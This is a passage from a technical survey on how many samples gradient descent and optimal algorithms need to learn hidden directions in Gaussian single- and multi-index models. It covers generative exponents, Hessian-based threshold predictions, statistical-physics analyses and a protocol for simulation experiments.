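The activation also has to contain the right degree. When it differs from the link function, the average loss depends on the product of their degree-k coefficients instead of c_k². Ben Arous and colleagues give an example in which the label has parts of degree 2 and 4 but the activation lacks the degree-2 part, so the effective exponent becomes 4. Missing degrees are a common problem with ReLU and GeLU neurons that have no bias. Each of these activations equals z/2 plus an even function, so neither has a degree-3 part, and the average correlation loss of such a neuron is flat for y = z³ − 3z. A nonzero bias generally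 restores the missing degree. The sign of the product also matters, because a negative product pushes the correlation back towards zero. In a network, the second-layer weight can supply the correct sign.

### What correlations with the label can achieve

The d^(q−1) sample requirement applies to one-pass SGD. The statistical-query model gives a lower bound for a wider class of methods. In this model, the learner chooses a function of the input and label and receives only its average, with an error that an adversary may choose up to a tolerance τ. A correlational query must have the form y g(x), the label times a function of the input. Gradient descent on the squared error roughly fits this form, since its gradient is proportional to (f(x) − y)∇f(x) and the label enters only through y∇f(x).

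Such queries are weak because no single g can correlate strongly with many functions that are nearly uncorrelated with each other. In a large collection of random candidates for θ, two candidates typically have a correlation of about 1/√d, so the label functions they generate have a correlation of about d^(−q/2). Unless τ is below about d^(−q/4), the adversary can therefore answer "zero" to any query, and the answer will be valid for all but about d^(q/2) of the candidates. There are far more candidates than that, so a polynomial number of queries cannot find θ. The average of n samples has an error of about 1/√n, so reaching a τ of d^(−q/4) requires about d^(q/2) samples.

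That last step is a heuristic, because the proof allows an adversary to choose the error, whereas sampling noise is random. Barzilai and Shamir collect problems for which the resulting predictions are too pessimistic. For correlational methods on single-index models, however, Damian, Nichani and colleagues reached the bound, up to logarithmic factors, by averaging the loss over a neighbourhood of the current weights.

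### The generative exponent

General statistical queries may use any function of the input and the label together, including y² g(x) or an average over the samples with large labels. The relevant coefficients are then functions of the label,

ζ_k(y) = E[He_k(z) | y],

and the generative exponent s is the first k of at least 1 for which ζ_k is not zero for almost every label. Since s is also the smallest information exponent that any function of the label can achieve, it is never larger than q.

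The calculation of δ_alg already used the first two coefficients, ζ₁(y) = E[z | y] and ζ₂(y) = m(y) − 1, where m(y) = E[z² | y]. δ_alg is 0 if s = 1, positive and finite if s = 2, and infinite if s > 2. Repeating the query argument with ζ_k in place of c_k gives a lower bound of d^(s/2) samples.

According to *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, every non-constant polynomial has s = 2 if it is even and s = 1 otherwise, however high its information exponent q. Applying a one-to-one function to the labels or adding Gaussian noise to them does not change s. The gap between s and q is largest for y = εz, where ε is independent Gaussian noise. The label has mean zero at every z, so q is infinite, but squaring the label turns the problem into noisy phase retrieval, so s = 2.

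Transforming the label does not help for y = z² exp(−z²). A typical label has four possible projections, ±a and ±b, with a below 1 and b above 1. The probability of each is proportional to the Gaussian density divided by the slope of the link function, which simplifies to a constant divided by |z² − 1|. The contributions of ±a and ±b to the conditional mean of z² − 1 therefore cancel, so m(y) = 1 for every label and s = 4.

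The table gives the number of samples each kind of method needs, ignoring constant factors in every row and logarithmic factors in every row except the first.

| Label y | q | s | One-pass SGD | Best correlational method | Best known efficient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z² | 2 | 2 | d log d | d | d |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d² | d^1.5 | d |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | d³ | d² | d |
| z² exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | d³ | d² | d² |

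The last two rows have the same q but need different remedies. For the fourth Hermite polynomial, z⁴ − 6z² + 3, numerical integration gives δ_alg ≈ 0.64, close to the value for phase retrieval. At d = 1,000, the best spectral method needs about 640 samples for weak recovery, while one-pass SGD on the raw labels needs on the order of a billion. Training on a suitable function of the label removes most of that excess, and changing the loss or reusing samples can have the same effect. For z² exp(−z²), none of these changes reduces the requirement below order d² samples, although one-pass SGD still needs more than that by a factor of d.

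### The partial-trace estimator

The last column of the table relies on an algorithm that succeeds with d^(s/2) samples, or d if that is larger. *Computational-Statistical Gaps* constructs such an algorithm from the degree-s Hermite tensor, an array with s indices that generalizes He_s to vector inputs. The average of T(y) times this tensor has an expected value proportional to the s-fold product of θ with itself. But the array has d^s entries, and with few samples it is nearly all noise. The algorithm therefore takes a partial trace, setting two indices equal and summing over them, then repeating until one or two indices remain. Because θ has length one, each sum preserves the signal while averaging over much of the noise.

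For s = 1 there is nothing to sum, and the result is the weighted average of the inputs. For s = 2 it is the spectral matrix D, apart from a multiple of the identity. For s = 4, working out the sums gives

M = (1/n) Σᵢ T(yᵢ) [(|xᵢ|² − d − 4) xᵢxᵢᵀ − (|xᵢ|² − d − 2) I],

whose expected value is c θθᵀ with c = E[T(y) He₄(z)]. Compared with D, each sample has an extra weight that depends on whether its input is longer or shorter than average. The squared length |x|² fluctuates around d by about √(2d), which makes the random part of M larger than that of D by the same factor. The random eigenvalues have size of order d/√n, and the signal stands out once n is of order d². More precisely, an eigenvalue separates from the bulk at

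n = 2d² E[T(y)²] / c².

*Computational-Statistical Gaps* derives this transition for the eigenvalues. In simulations at d = 4,096, the eigenvector starts to correlate with θ at the same point.

For y = z² exp(−z²), using the raw labels as T puts the transition at about 1.63d². Subtracting the mean label lowers it to 0.51d², because the mean adds noise but no signal. The best choice, T = ζ₄, gives about 0.36d².

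When s is odd, the partial trace leaves a vector. For s = 3, this vector is the average of T(y)(|x|² − d − 2)x. With order d^1.5 samples, its correlation with θ is only about d^(−1/4), but this is far above the 1/√d of a random start. The algorithm then feeds the estimate back into the full Hermite tensor for about log d rounds, using fresh samples each time, until the estimate is accurate. If the link function is unknown, a random polynomial of the label can serve as T, though with a worse constant, and s can be chosen using held-out data.

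The same exponent appears in a lower bound for low-degree polynomials, a class of tests that includes many spectral methods. The agreement between the two bounds and the algorithm is the main reason to regard d^(s/2) as the limit for efficient algorithms, although special methods beat it for some noiseless link functions. A neural network can also reach this limit. Chen, Wu and colleagues trained a two-layer network on z² exp(−z²), for which s = 4, with a modified gradient method and found that log n rose with log d at a slope close to 2, matching s/2. Ordinary one-pass SGD would need on the order of d^(s−1) samples, or d³ here, even with the best transformation of the label.

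### Several hidden directions

With several hidden projections, a network can learn the directions in stages, as AMP does in the grand staircase, and the number of samples it needs depends on the hardest stage. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure the difficulty of that stage with a number called the leap. They write the label as a sum of products of Hermite polynomials, put the terms in order, and count each term's total degree in the coordinates that no earlier term contains. For example, He₃(z₂) counts as three if z₂ is new. The leap is the largest count for any term, under the ordering that makes this largest count as small as possible.

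The product z₁z₂z₃z₄ has leap 4, because it gives a neuron no signal until the neuron correlates with all four directions. The sum z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has leap 1, because each term adds only one new direction. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that one-pass SGD needs about d^(leap−1) or d steps, whichever is larger. They proved this for a class of functions and a modified procedure for training two-layer networks. For a function of a single direction, the leap is q, so the rate matches the earlier one.

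The stages are visible in the training curve. In an experiment with d = 100 and inputs of ±1, the label was the sum of z₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 coordinates. A network with 300 neurons learned the terms one after another, with long plateaus in the error between them. It learned z₁ in roughly d steps, the next two terms in about d³ steps each, and the last in about d⁴. The terms add one, four, four and five new coordinates, which matches these step counts. A plateau can therefore mean that the network is still learning the next directions, and stopping training there would make the threshold look higher than it is.

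The leap, like q, is computed from the raw labels. *The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) defines the counterpart of s for several directions. Each stage of the procedure conditions on the label and on all the projections found so far, then finds the lowest degree at which some Hermite moment of the remaining projections is not zero. It adds the directions that this moment reveals and repeats. The generative leap exponent is the largest degree used at any stage, and the required number of samples grows as d raised to half this exponent, or as d if that is larger. As for a single direction, an algorithm achieves this rate and a low-degree lower bound matches it.

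The exponent is at most 2 for all polynomials, for intersections of half-spaces, and for every fixed ReLU network that depends on a few hidden projections. The standard exception is parity, the sign of z₁z₂…z_r. Its label takes only two values, so transforming it can't lower the exponent. Both exponents therefore equal r, and parity needs about d^(r/2) samples.

The partial trace also fails for parity. The expected tensor is a symmetrized product of r perpendicular directions, so setting two indices equal and summing takes inner products of perpendicular vectors, which are zero. Reshaping the tensor into a d × d^(r−1) matrix Φ and taking the leading eigenvectors of ΦΦᵀ avoids this problem but needs d^((2r−1)/3) samples. The excess comes from terms that pair a sample with itself. Damian, Lee and Bruna showed that leaving those terms out reduces the requirement to d^(r/2). Their method also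 replaces the product T(yᵢ)T(yⱼ) with a general similarity function of the two labels, so the user does not need to know the link function.

### Constants, logarithms and running time

The exponent describes how the sample requirement grows as d goes to infinity, but at a given d the constant in front can matter more. For example, changing the coefficient in the exponential of z² exp(−z²) from 1 to 1.1 makes the cancellation in m(y) inexact and lowers s from 4 to 2. The number of samples is then proportional to d, but numerical integration puts δ_alg at roughly 75, or 150 times the value for phase retrieval. At d = 100, that is roughly 7,500 samples, more than the 3,600 (0.36d²) that the partial-trace estimator needs for the original function.

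Large generative exponents are generally this fragile. Damian, Lee and Bruna proved that applying almost any fixed linear map to the hidden projections lowers the generative leap exponent of a noiseless model to 2 or less. For real data, a large but finite δ_alg is therefore more likely than an exact s of 4. When computing s numerically, it is better to report the size of E[ζ₂(y)²], not just whether it is zero.

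Noise can also increase the constant without changing the exponent. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* analyzes even link functions with s = 2 and labels y = √λ h(z) + ε, where a small λ means a weak signal. As λ falls, δ_IT grows no faster than 1/λ, but δ_alg grows like λ^(−β), where β is the lowest power of h with a nonzero degree-2 coefficient. For h(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, β is 2, so reducing λ tenfold multiplies δ_alg by about 100.

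The number of hidden directions also affects the constant. Damian, Lee and Bruna give an example with r directions in which the second stage requires the exact orientation of the directions found in the first. They conjecture that the sample requirement grows exponentially with r but stays proportional to d.

Logarithms are hard to tell apart from small powers in simulations. Between d = 1,000 and d = 4,000, log d increases by a factor of 1.2, and so does d^0.13. A fitted slope slightly above 1 in a plot of log n against log d is therefore compatible with n growing as d log d.

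The partial-trace estimator takes about d^(s/2+1) operations, roughly the time needed to read the data, and order d memory beyond the data. When s is above 2, more computation can reduce the number of samples needed. Building a larger tensor from products of several samples before taking the trace should lower the constant in front of d^(s/2), which the low-degree bound allows. There is then no single sharp constant comparable to δ_alg = 1/2 for phase retrieval, so a comparison between a network and the best algorithm has to state how much computation each may use.

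## Predicting the threshold of a given network

Montanari and Wang showed how to compute δ_NN before training for a network that uses the whole data set at every step. The calculation uses the link function, the activation, the loss, the step size and the distribution of the starting weights. It follows training through two stages. During the short first stage, the network cannot learn the hard directions. In the second, it learns them only if the empirical risk curves downwards along them.

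### The first steps of training

Gradient descent starts from random weight vectors of length one and trains only the first layer. Earlier work had shown that, under some conditions on the network, it learns the easy directions at any positive δ, within a number of steps that does not grow with d. Montanari and Wang proved that it cannot learn the hard directions in any such number of steps.

The reason is easiest to see for a single neuron. Its gradient is an average of the inputs, each multiplied by a number that depends on the label y and the neuron's projection v = w·x. As with the label-weighted averages in phase retrieval, the component along a hard θ cancels up to a random remainder of order 1/√d. A bounded number of steps can increase the starting correlation by a constant factor, but the result is still of order 1/√d and tends to zero as d grows.

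The weights nevertheless move a good deal, and the training error falls. For each sample, one step of gradient descent subtracts (1/n) F x from w, where F is the step size times the slope of the loss with respect to v. This changes the sample's own projection by F|x|²/n. Since |x|² is close to d, the change is about F/δ, which does not vanish in high dimension. In the GeLU experiment, where the step size was 1.5, one step at δ = 6 can move a training sample's projection by up to 0.28 towards a better fit. A fresh sample's projection gets no such shift. The neuron therefore overfits to some extent before it has learned anything about θ.

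### The Hessian as a spectral method

After this stage the gradient is small, and the curvature of the risk decides what happens next. The Hessian weights each sample's outer product xxᵀ by a function g of the label and the projection. For one neuron with second-layer weight 1 and no bias, this function is

g(y, v) = ℓ″ σ′(v)² + ℓ′ σ″(v).

Here ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the prediction σ(v). Descent directions have negative eigenvalues, so the relevant end of the spectrum is the lower one, and the signs are the reverse of those in an ordinary spectral method. In phase retrieval, the best weights would be proportional to 1/y − 1, which is −T*(y).

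The GeLU neuron with Huber loss weights samples very differently from the optimal method. If v = 0, a sample with label 0.01 gets a weight of about 0.24 and one with label 10 gets −0.80. The best weights for these labels are in the ratio 99 to −0.9. So the neuron makes little use of samples with very small labels, which the optimal method relies on heavily near its threshold. The neuron's weights also depend on v, although v gives no further information about the size of z once the label is known. For example, a sample with label 10 gets −0.80 if v = 0 but +0.11 if v = 2.

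The Hessian is harder to analyze than the matrices of Lu and Li because its weights g depend on w, and w depends on the same inputs that appear in the outer products. Montanari and Wang dealt with this by noting that a few steps of gradient descent use little of the information in the data. Each step multiplies the data matrix by the current weights and multiplies its transpose by the resulting slopes. Given the results of these few multiplications, the rest of the data matrix is distributed like a fresh Gaussian matrix. The Hessian is therefore a matrix with fresh inputs plus a low-rank correction, which leaves the bulk unchanged and can only produce isolated eigenvalues.

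### The equations for the transition

Let G be the value of g for a typical training sample after t steps, and define

r = −G/(λ + G),

where λ has to exceed every value of −G. The equations at the transition then look just like those for a spectral method with a chosen preprocessing function:

E[(z² − 1) r] = E[r²] = 1/δ.

As before, E[r²] = 1/δ fixes λ, and an eigenvalue lies outside the bulk, here below it, if E[(z² − 1) r] is greater than 1/δ. (Montanari and Wang write the equations with the Stieltjes transform, a function that encodes the spectrum. Its value at the relevant point is δ/λ in the notation used here.)

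Training adds one requirement. An isolated eigenvalue helps gradient descent only if it is negative, since otherwise the risk bends upwards in that direction too. The lower edge of the bulk is at −λ(1/δ + E[r]). If that is zero or less, any eigenvalue below the bulk is negative and the equations stand. If the whole bulk is positive, the eigenvalue has to cross zero, and the conditions at the transition become

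E[r] = −1/δ and E[z² r] = 0.

With several hard directions, the matrix of products of the hard projections replaces z², and the transition occurs when the first eigenvalue associated with that matrix separates. If there are also easy directions, the network has already learned them by the transition, and they affect the outcome through v.

The actual Hessian can have other isolated eigenvalues whose eigenvectors are unrelated to the hard directions. Anyone inspecting the spectrum of a trained network should therefore also check each isolated eigenvalue's eigenvector. In a simulation, where θ is known, this takes one inner product.

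### Following the predictions during training

The only missing ingredient is the joint distribution of v, y and z after t steps. Dynamical mean-field theory, a method that physicists developed for disordered magnets, supplies it without simulating a network in d dimensions. In phase retrieval with one neuron, the theory reduces training to two scalar equations:

v_t = ω_t − (1/δ) Σ_{s<t} R(t,s) F_s

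w_{t+1} = w_t − Σ_{s≤t} K(t,s) w_s + q_t

The first equation describes the projection of one training sample. The Gaussian variable ω_t is the projection that a fresh sample would have, and the sum is how much the training sample shifted its own projection in earlier steps. At t = 1 the sum is F₀/δ, as in the calculation above. The second equation describes one coordinate of the weight vector, multiplied by √d. It starts as a standard Gaussian variable, and q_t is the Gaussian noise that the gradient adds to it.

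Each equation depends on quantities computed from the other. The covariance of ω at steps t and s is E[w_t w_s], and that of q is E[F_t F_s]/δ. R(t,s) is the average sensitivity of w_t to the earlier noise q_s, and K(t,s) is the average sensitivity of F_t to ω_s. Every quantity at step t depends only on earlier ones, so a program can compute them in order. The amount of computation grows with the number of steps but does not depend on d.

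The whole recipe is then:

1. Choose a value of δ and run the recursion to step t with many random draws. Montanari and Wang used 900,000.
2. Compute G for every draw and solve E[r²] = 1/δ for λ.
3. Check whether the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue below the bulk that is due to θ.
4. Search over δ for the smallest value at which it does. The recursion has to run again each time, because the amount of overfitting depends on δ. The result is the threshold after t steps, δ*(t).
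5. Repeat for larger t and extrapolate. The limit is the predicted δ_NN.

For noiseless phase retrieval with the GeLU activation and the Huber loss, which switches from quadratic to linear at an error of 1, the threshold starts at about 4.35, rises to 5.85 after ten steps and levels off near 6.05. Montanari and Wang also tried an activation that almost matches the link function, 9(1 − exp(−v²/9)), which is close to v² when v is small. With this activation, the threshold starts at about 2.0, reaches 3.2 after ten steps and tends to about 3.6, which is still about seven times the optimal 1/2. They followed training for 25 steps and obtained both limits by fitting a polynomial in 1/t, so the second decimal is only approximate.

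In both examples, training makes the curvature less informative, probably because the neuron overfits. At a random start, a large label usually means the prediction is too low, and the term ℓ′σ″ gives such samples negative weights as long as v is not too large. As the neuron fits its training samples, the errors shrink, and so does ℓ′. The remaining term, ℓ″σ′², is never negative and depends on the label only through what the neuron has memorized.

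### Why the prediction exceeds the optimum

Montanari and Wang conclude that a network will in general miss the optimum, since its preprocessing function would have to coincide with the best one by luck. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument behind δ_alg also shows how much a given mismatch costs. Write m(y) for E[z² | y] as before, and let

ρ = E[(m(y) − 1) r] / √(E[(m(y) − 1)²] E[r²]).

This number measures how well r lines up with its ideal value, m(y) − 1, and it equals 1 only if the two are proportional. Combining it with the equations for the transition gives

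δ*(t) ≥ δ_alg/ρ²,

with equality whenever the edge of the bulk is at or below zero. An initial threshold of 4.35 corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.34, and one of 2.0 to ρ = 0.5. A network can lose alignment because the average of r at a given label has the wrong shape, or because r varies between samples with the same label.

Montanari and Wang describe a case in which only the shape matters. Suppose the activation is flat and quadratic at zero, like the near-quadratic one above, and the starting weights are smaller than any fixed power of 1/d that matters for the argument. All predictions then stay practically zero for a long time, and gradient descent amounts to repeated multiplication by the Hessian at w = 0. Each sample's weight in this Hessian is proportional to ℓ′(y, 0), which for the Huber loss is −min(y, 1). All samples with labels above 1 therefore get the same weight, and those with labels near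 zero get almost none, instead of a large weight of the opposite sign. Solving the two transition equations numerically for this function gives λ ≈ 1.9 and a threshold of about 2.1. The random variation from v is gone, but the neuron still needs four times as many samples as the best spectral method.

### Earlier predictions from statistical physics

Physicists had described the same mechanism some years earlier, but they made assumptions about where training ends up instead of following it step by step. *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2020) studies a neuron with output v² and a weight vector of fixed length. The neuron is trained on the loss (v² − z²)² by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps.

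They argued that training first falls into threshold states, which are high-loss minima that are barely stable because the bulk of the Hessian's spectrum just touches zero. They measured the loss of these states by training on shuffled labels, which contain no signal. Runs with the true labels approached the same loss and fell below it only when δ was large enough for the Hessian to have an isolated negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector points towards θ.

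Computing a numerical threshold from this requires the joint distribution of v and z at the threshold states. The paper approximated this distribution with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique for averaging over random systems, and obtained a threshold of 13.8. Most of its simulated runs succeeded at a much lower δ, below about 7. The paper left the discrepancy open but suggested that large finite-dimension effects might be responsible.

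Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, worked out how such an effect arises. They divided the loss by a + z² with a = 1, which gives the Hessian weights

g = 4(3v² − z²)/(a + z²).

The division keeps these weights above −4. Without the division, a few samples with very large labels can push the lower end of the bulk arbitrarily far down at a random starting point, and then no eigenvalue can lie below it.

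At a random start, the Hessian has an eigenvector correlated with θ when δ exceeds 1.13. At the threshold states, δ must exceed about 6.55 according to a calculation that samples the states by simulation, or 6.9 according to the replica method. For δ between 1.13 and 6.55, the risk initially slopes down towards θ, but the eigenvector correlated with θ disappears during the descent. At δ ≈ 5.05, for example, it lasts until time 3 in the paper's units.

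In infinite dimension, this early help is useless because the direction disappears before the correlation becomes sizeable. The correlation grows roughly like exp(ct)/√d, where c depends on the curvature, so it needs a time of about log d/(2c). In a simulation, however, log d is small, and the neuron can escape in time. Bonnaire and colleagues show a run with d = 2,048 that recovered θ at δ = 3.1, less than half the predicted threshold. Larger simulations remove the effect only very slowly, because doubling the time the correlation needs requires squaring the dimension.

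The value 1.13 that Bonnaire and colleagues computed is unrelated to AMP's threshold for full recovery, 1.128, which rounds to the same number. Their value applies to their loss with a = 1 and a random starting point, and gradient descent in high dimension fails at that sample ratio and far above it. Their paper mentions both numbers, so a reader looking for the optimum can easily pick the wrong one.

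A third approach is to count the minima that could trap gradient descent. *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* does this for the same family of losses, mainly with a = 0.01. It uses the Kac–Rice formula, which gives the average number of points where the gradient vanishes with a given loss and correlation with θ. The formula also predicts the joint distribution of v and z at these points, from which one can compute whether the Hessian has an isolated negative eigenvalue.

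Among the minima uncorrelated with θ, those with the highest loss become unstable towards θ at δ ≈ 2.76 and those with the lowest loss at δ ≈ 4.39. The count of minima, an upper bound, rules them out only above 7.49. Between 4.39 and 7.49, it still includes exponentially many apparent minima, but each has a downward direction that the count misses because one eigenvalue among d barely affects the count. A guarantee based on the absence of bad minima would therefore require many more samples than gradient descent needs.

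The study also shows severe overfitting at the typical minimum, where v aligns closely with z, up to sign, on the training samples even though w has no correlation with θ.

Predicting a single threshold within the range from 2.76 to 4.39 requires knowing which minima trap training. The study assumes that the most numerous ones do, and its simulations agree well with that choice. An earlier analysis of the same loss put the transition at about 4.0. The study's theory has two weaknesses. It averages the number of minima over data sets, so a few unusual data sets can dominate the average, and parts of the derivation have only the level of rigour usual in theoretical physics.

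| Neuron and loss | At a random start | Late in training | Source of the late value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU, Huber loss | 4.35 | 6.05 | Montanari and Wang, recursion |
| Near-quadratic, Huber loss | 2.0 | 3.6 | Montanari and Wang, recursion |
| v², loss (v² − z²)² | not given | 13.8 | Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, replica method |
| v², loss divided by 1 + z² | 1.13 | 6.55 | Bonnaire and colleagues, sampled threshold states |
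| v², loss divided by 0.01 + z² | not given | 2.76 to 4.39 | *Topological Exploration*, count of minima |

All five rows concern the same estimation problem, whose optimal threshold is 1/2. The last three also share an activation. Their thresholds differ partly because the approximations differ, but the loss clearly has a large effect.

Montanari and Wang regard the physics calculations as right about the mechanism but not, in general, as an exact description of gradient descent. The calculations assume that training goes to threshold states, whereas the recursion computes where it goes for a given step size and starting point. The recursion therefore has to be run again whenever the step size or starting point changes.

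### What is proved and what is conjectured

Montanari and Wang prove that, after a fixed number of steps t and in the limit where n and d grow together, the Hessian has a negative isolated eigenvalue when δ is above δ*(t). Its eigenvector keeps a nonzero correlation with the hard directions, whereas none of the Hessian's lowest eigenvectors does when δ is below δ*(t). A second theorem extends this to large t if the recursion converges.

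The theory's assumptions exclude some common choices. The activation must have a continuous second derivative, which allows GeLU but excludes ReLU. The loss must have bounded first and second derivatives, which rules out the squared error unless the labels and the activation are bounded. The theory also assumes that the inputs are independent Gaussian variables. It covers only a single neuron or a very wide network, leaving intermediate widths an open problem.

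That this transition decides whether gradient descent learns θ is a hypothesis. The argument for it is heuristic. After a bounded number of steps, the weights differ from the mean-field prediction by an amount of order 1/√d. If the Hessian has an eigenvalue −κ whose eigenvector points partly towards θ, each step multiplies the deviation in that direction by about 1 + ηκ, where η is the step size. The correlation then becomes sizeable after roughly

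log d / (2 log(1 + ηκ))

steps. This number grows with d, while the theorems apply only to a number of steps that stays fixed as d grows. Nobody has proved that the Hessian keeps the predicted form for that long, or that gradient descent has no other way of finding θ below the threshold. The evidence comes from simulations, in which the success rate rises close to the predicted values for both activations.

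The same estimate explains why learning is slow just above the threshold. There κ is close to zero, so the number of steps is very large, and the neuron overfits for a long time before it generalizes. A run that stops during this period will look like a failure.

The order of the limits also affects how accurate the prediction is at a particular d. The calculation of δ_NN takes d to be so large that the Hessian settles into its late form before the correlation grows. At d = 4,000 the correlation has to grow by a factor of only about 60, and Montanari and Wang note that at moderate d the neuron may therefore learn at a smaller δ than predicted. The gap between δ_NN and the initial threshold δ*(0) indicates how large the error can be. For the GeLU neuron the range runs from 4.35 to 6.05, so a prediction of 6 cannot be far off. For the loss that Bonnaire and colleagues studied it runs from 1.13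 to 6.55, so the late value alone is a poor guide to what a simulation of ordinary size will show.

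## Measuring the threshold by simulation

The predicted δ_NN applies in the limit of infinite dimension, and only to a single neuron or a very wide network. A simulation can test any network, including the ReLU networks that the theory excludes. But it measures how often training succeeds at a finite d within a finite number of steps, and several ordinary choices can change the result by a factor of two.

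### A protocol

1. Write down the link function, noise, activation, loss, width, distribution of starting weights, step size and maximum number of steps. A change in any of them can change the threshold.
2. Choose the success criterion before the first run. For one hidden direction, a correlation with θ of at least 1/2, ignoring sign, works well.
3. Choose three or four dimensions that span at least a factor of four. At each one, choose values of δ that cover the whole rise from almost no successes to almost no failures.
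4. For every run, draw a new hidden vector, new inputs and new starting weights, and save the random seeds.
5. Run AMP or the best spectral method on the same data, with the same criterion.
6. Record the correlation throughout training as well as at the end.
7. For each d, fit a sigmoid curve to the success rates. Report the δ at which it crosses one half, with its uncertainty, and whether this midpoint moves as d grows.

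The criterion has to be well above what random weights achieve. At d = 1,000, a single random weight vector has a correlation of about 0.03 with θ, so it would almost never reach 1/2 by chance. For a network with m neurons, a natural measure is the length of θ's projection onto the span of the weight vectors. Its chance level is about √(m/d), which at d = 1,000 is 0.25 for 64 neurons and 0.51 for 256. An untrained network with 256 neurons would meet the criterion about half the time, so an experiment with that many neurons needs a larger d or a stricter criterion.

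Running the optimal algorithm on the same data checks the code and shows how far the chosen dimensions are from the infinite limit. In phase retrieval, AMP should reach a correlation of 1/2 at about δ = 0.83, and the best spectral method should reach it at about 1.04. If they don't, the code has a bug or d is too small. AMP also needs enough rounds, because at δ = 0.83 each early round multiplies the correlation by about 1.29. At d = 1,000, the correlation therefore takes more than ten rounds to grow from 0.03 to 1/2.

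An AMP program that starts at exactly zero overlap needs a small change to its link function, like the one Barbier and colleagues made. The labels in their "symmetric door" data changed at z = ±0.674489, but they gave AMP a rule with one edge moved to 0.6745. The loss of accuracy was too small to notice.

### The single-neuron experiments

Montanari and Wang followed most of this protocol in their phase retrieval experiments, with 60 independent runs at each combination of d and δ. Training lasted at most 1,000 steps. It ended early 100 steps after the correlation reached 0.9, or if the correlation changed by less than 0.01 over 500 steps. The transitions appeared near the predicted values, 6 for GeLU and 3.6 for the near-quadratic activation. When they instead started the GeLU neuron from the optimal spectral estimate, it succeeded at about a fifth of the sample ratio it otherwise needed.

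A success rate p estimated from N independent runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). With 60 runs and p = 1/2, this is 0.065, so 30 successes are compatible with a true rate between about 0.37 and 0.63. If all 60 runs fail, the true rate could still be as high as 0.05.

The uncertainty in δ depends on how steep the curve is. Suppose the success rate follows a logistic curve and rises from 10% to 90% over an interval of width w. The slope at the midpoint is then about 1.1/w, and 60 runs there locate the midpoint to within about 0.06w. If the rise takes one unit of δ, the error is 0.06, which is negligible next to a gap between 0.5 and 6. For such gaps, more runs per point add little, and computing time is better used for larger dimensions or longer training.

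Sampling error matters more when we test a repair that lowers the threshold only slightly, so it helps to train the original and repaired networks on the same data sets. Suppose that, out of 60 data sets, only the repaired network succeeds on 12 and only the original succeeds on 2. The success rates differ by 0.17, with a standard error of 0.06. If each network had separate data sets, the standard error would be about 0.09 for success rates near one half, and the same difference would be much less convincing.

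The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Running from sixty starting points on a single data set measures how much the outcome depends on the starting point, but gives little information about how it varies between data sets.

### Runs that stop too early

Some networks fit their training data quickly but learn to predict new data only much later, often abruptly. This is called grokking. Montanari and Wang observed it in the GeLU neuron at d = 5,000, with a step size of 0.5.

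| δ | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 5 | The correlation with θ stayed near zero throughout |
| 10 | The neuron learned θ after about 300 steps |
| 15 | The neuron learned θ after about 100 steps |
| 50 | The neuron learned θ quickly, with almost no gap between training and test error |

They attribute the delay to the correlation growing slowly just above the threshold. Until the correlation becomes sizeable, the neuron overfits, and only the training error falls. At δ = 50 there is so much data that the training and test errors are close for any weights, which leaves little room for overfitting.

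With a limit of 200 steps, the run at δ = 10 would have counted as a failure and the run at δ = 15 as a success, so the measured threshold would have fallen between 10 and 15.

The limit of 1,000 steps in the main experiment was long enough to avoid most of this problem. At d = 4,000, the correlation starts near 0.016 and has to grow about thirtyfold to reach 1/2, which takes 1,000 steps at a steady 0.35% per step. The run at δ = 10 implies growth of about 1.2% per step, or roughly 3.6% at the main experiment's step size of 1.5. A run could therefore grow ten times more slowly than one at δ = 10 and still succeed in time, so the limit matters only very close to the threshold.

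One way to check for this problem in a new experiment is to plot the correlation on a logarithmic scale. In a run that is going to succeed, the correlation rises in a roughly straight line long before the rise is visible on a linear scale. Another check is to double the step limit and see whether the midpoint of the success curve moves.

The loss is a less reliable measure of success. In a run at δ = 17.5, the neuron learned θ almost perfectly, yet the training and test losses both levelled off near 0.6. This happened because a GeLU neuron is nearly flat for large negative inputs, so it cannot reproduce z² even when its direction is exactly right. If success had been defined as a low loss, this run would have counted as a failure. A better sign of success was that the gap between training and test loss, which had been large, closed.

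### Step sizes

Montanari and Wang tried a grid of step sizes for each activation and kept the one that gave the most accurate results, which was 1.5 for GeLU and 0.25 for the near-quadratic activation. Using either value for both would have mixed the effect of the activation with that of a badly chosen step size. Similarly, if a repaired network is compared with an existing one and only the repaired network has a tuned step size, part of its advantage may come from the tuning.

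Tuning can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose five step sizes each have a true success rate of 0.5, and the experimenter measures each one on 60 runs and reports the highest rate. The reported rate will average about 0.57. Choosing the step size on one set of runs and measuring the success rate on another removes this bias. The step size may also need to be tuned again at each dimension, because the best value can depend on d when the weights or the loss are scaled differently.

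### Finite dimension

At moderate d, a network may succeed below its asymptotic threshold because the curvature early in training still points towards θ. For this reason, a neuron trained by Bonnaire and colleagues recovered θ at less than half the predicted δ.

The GeLU neuron is much less prone to this. Because δ = 5 is above its initial threshold of 4.35, its curvature at a random start already has a downward direction correlated with θ. The run at δ = 5 and d = 5,000 still failed, which suggests that this direction stopped helping too early to matter.

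When early help does matter, the midpoint of the success curve moves to larger δ as d grows. A fixed step limit also causes this shift, because the number of steps required grows with log d. Raising the limit distinguishes the two causes, because it removes only the shift due to the limit. If the midpoint still moves by more than its error after the limit is raised, it is better to report the midpoint at each d than a single δ_NN.

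Memory use grows quickly with dimension. At d = 4,000 and δ = 6, the data matrix has 96 million entries. At d = 40,000 it would have 9.6 billion, about 38 gigabytes in single precision, while log d would rise only from 8.3 to 10.6. When the drift depends on log d, it is often more practical to compute the thresholds at the start of training and late in training, as in the previous section, and check whether the measured values lie between them.

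### Discontinuous transitions

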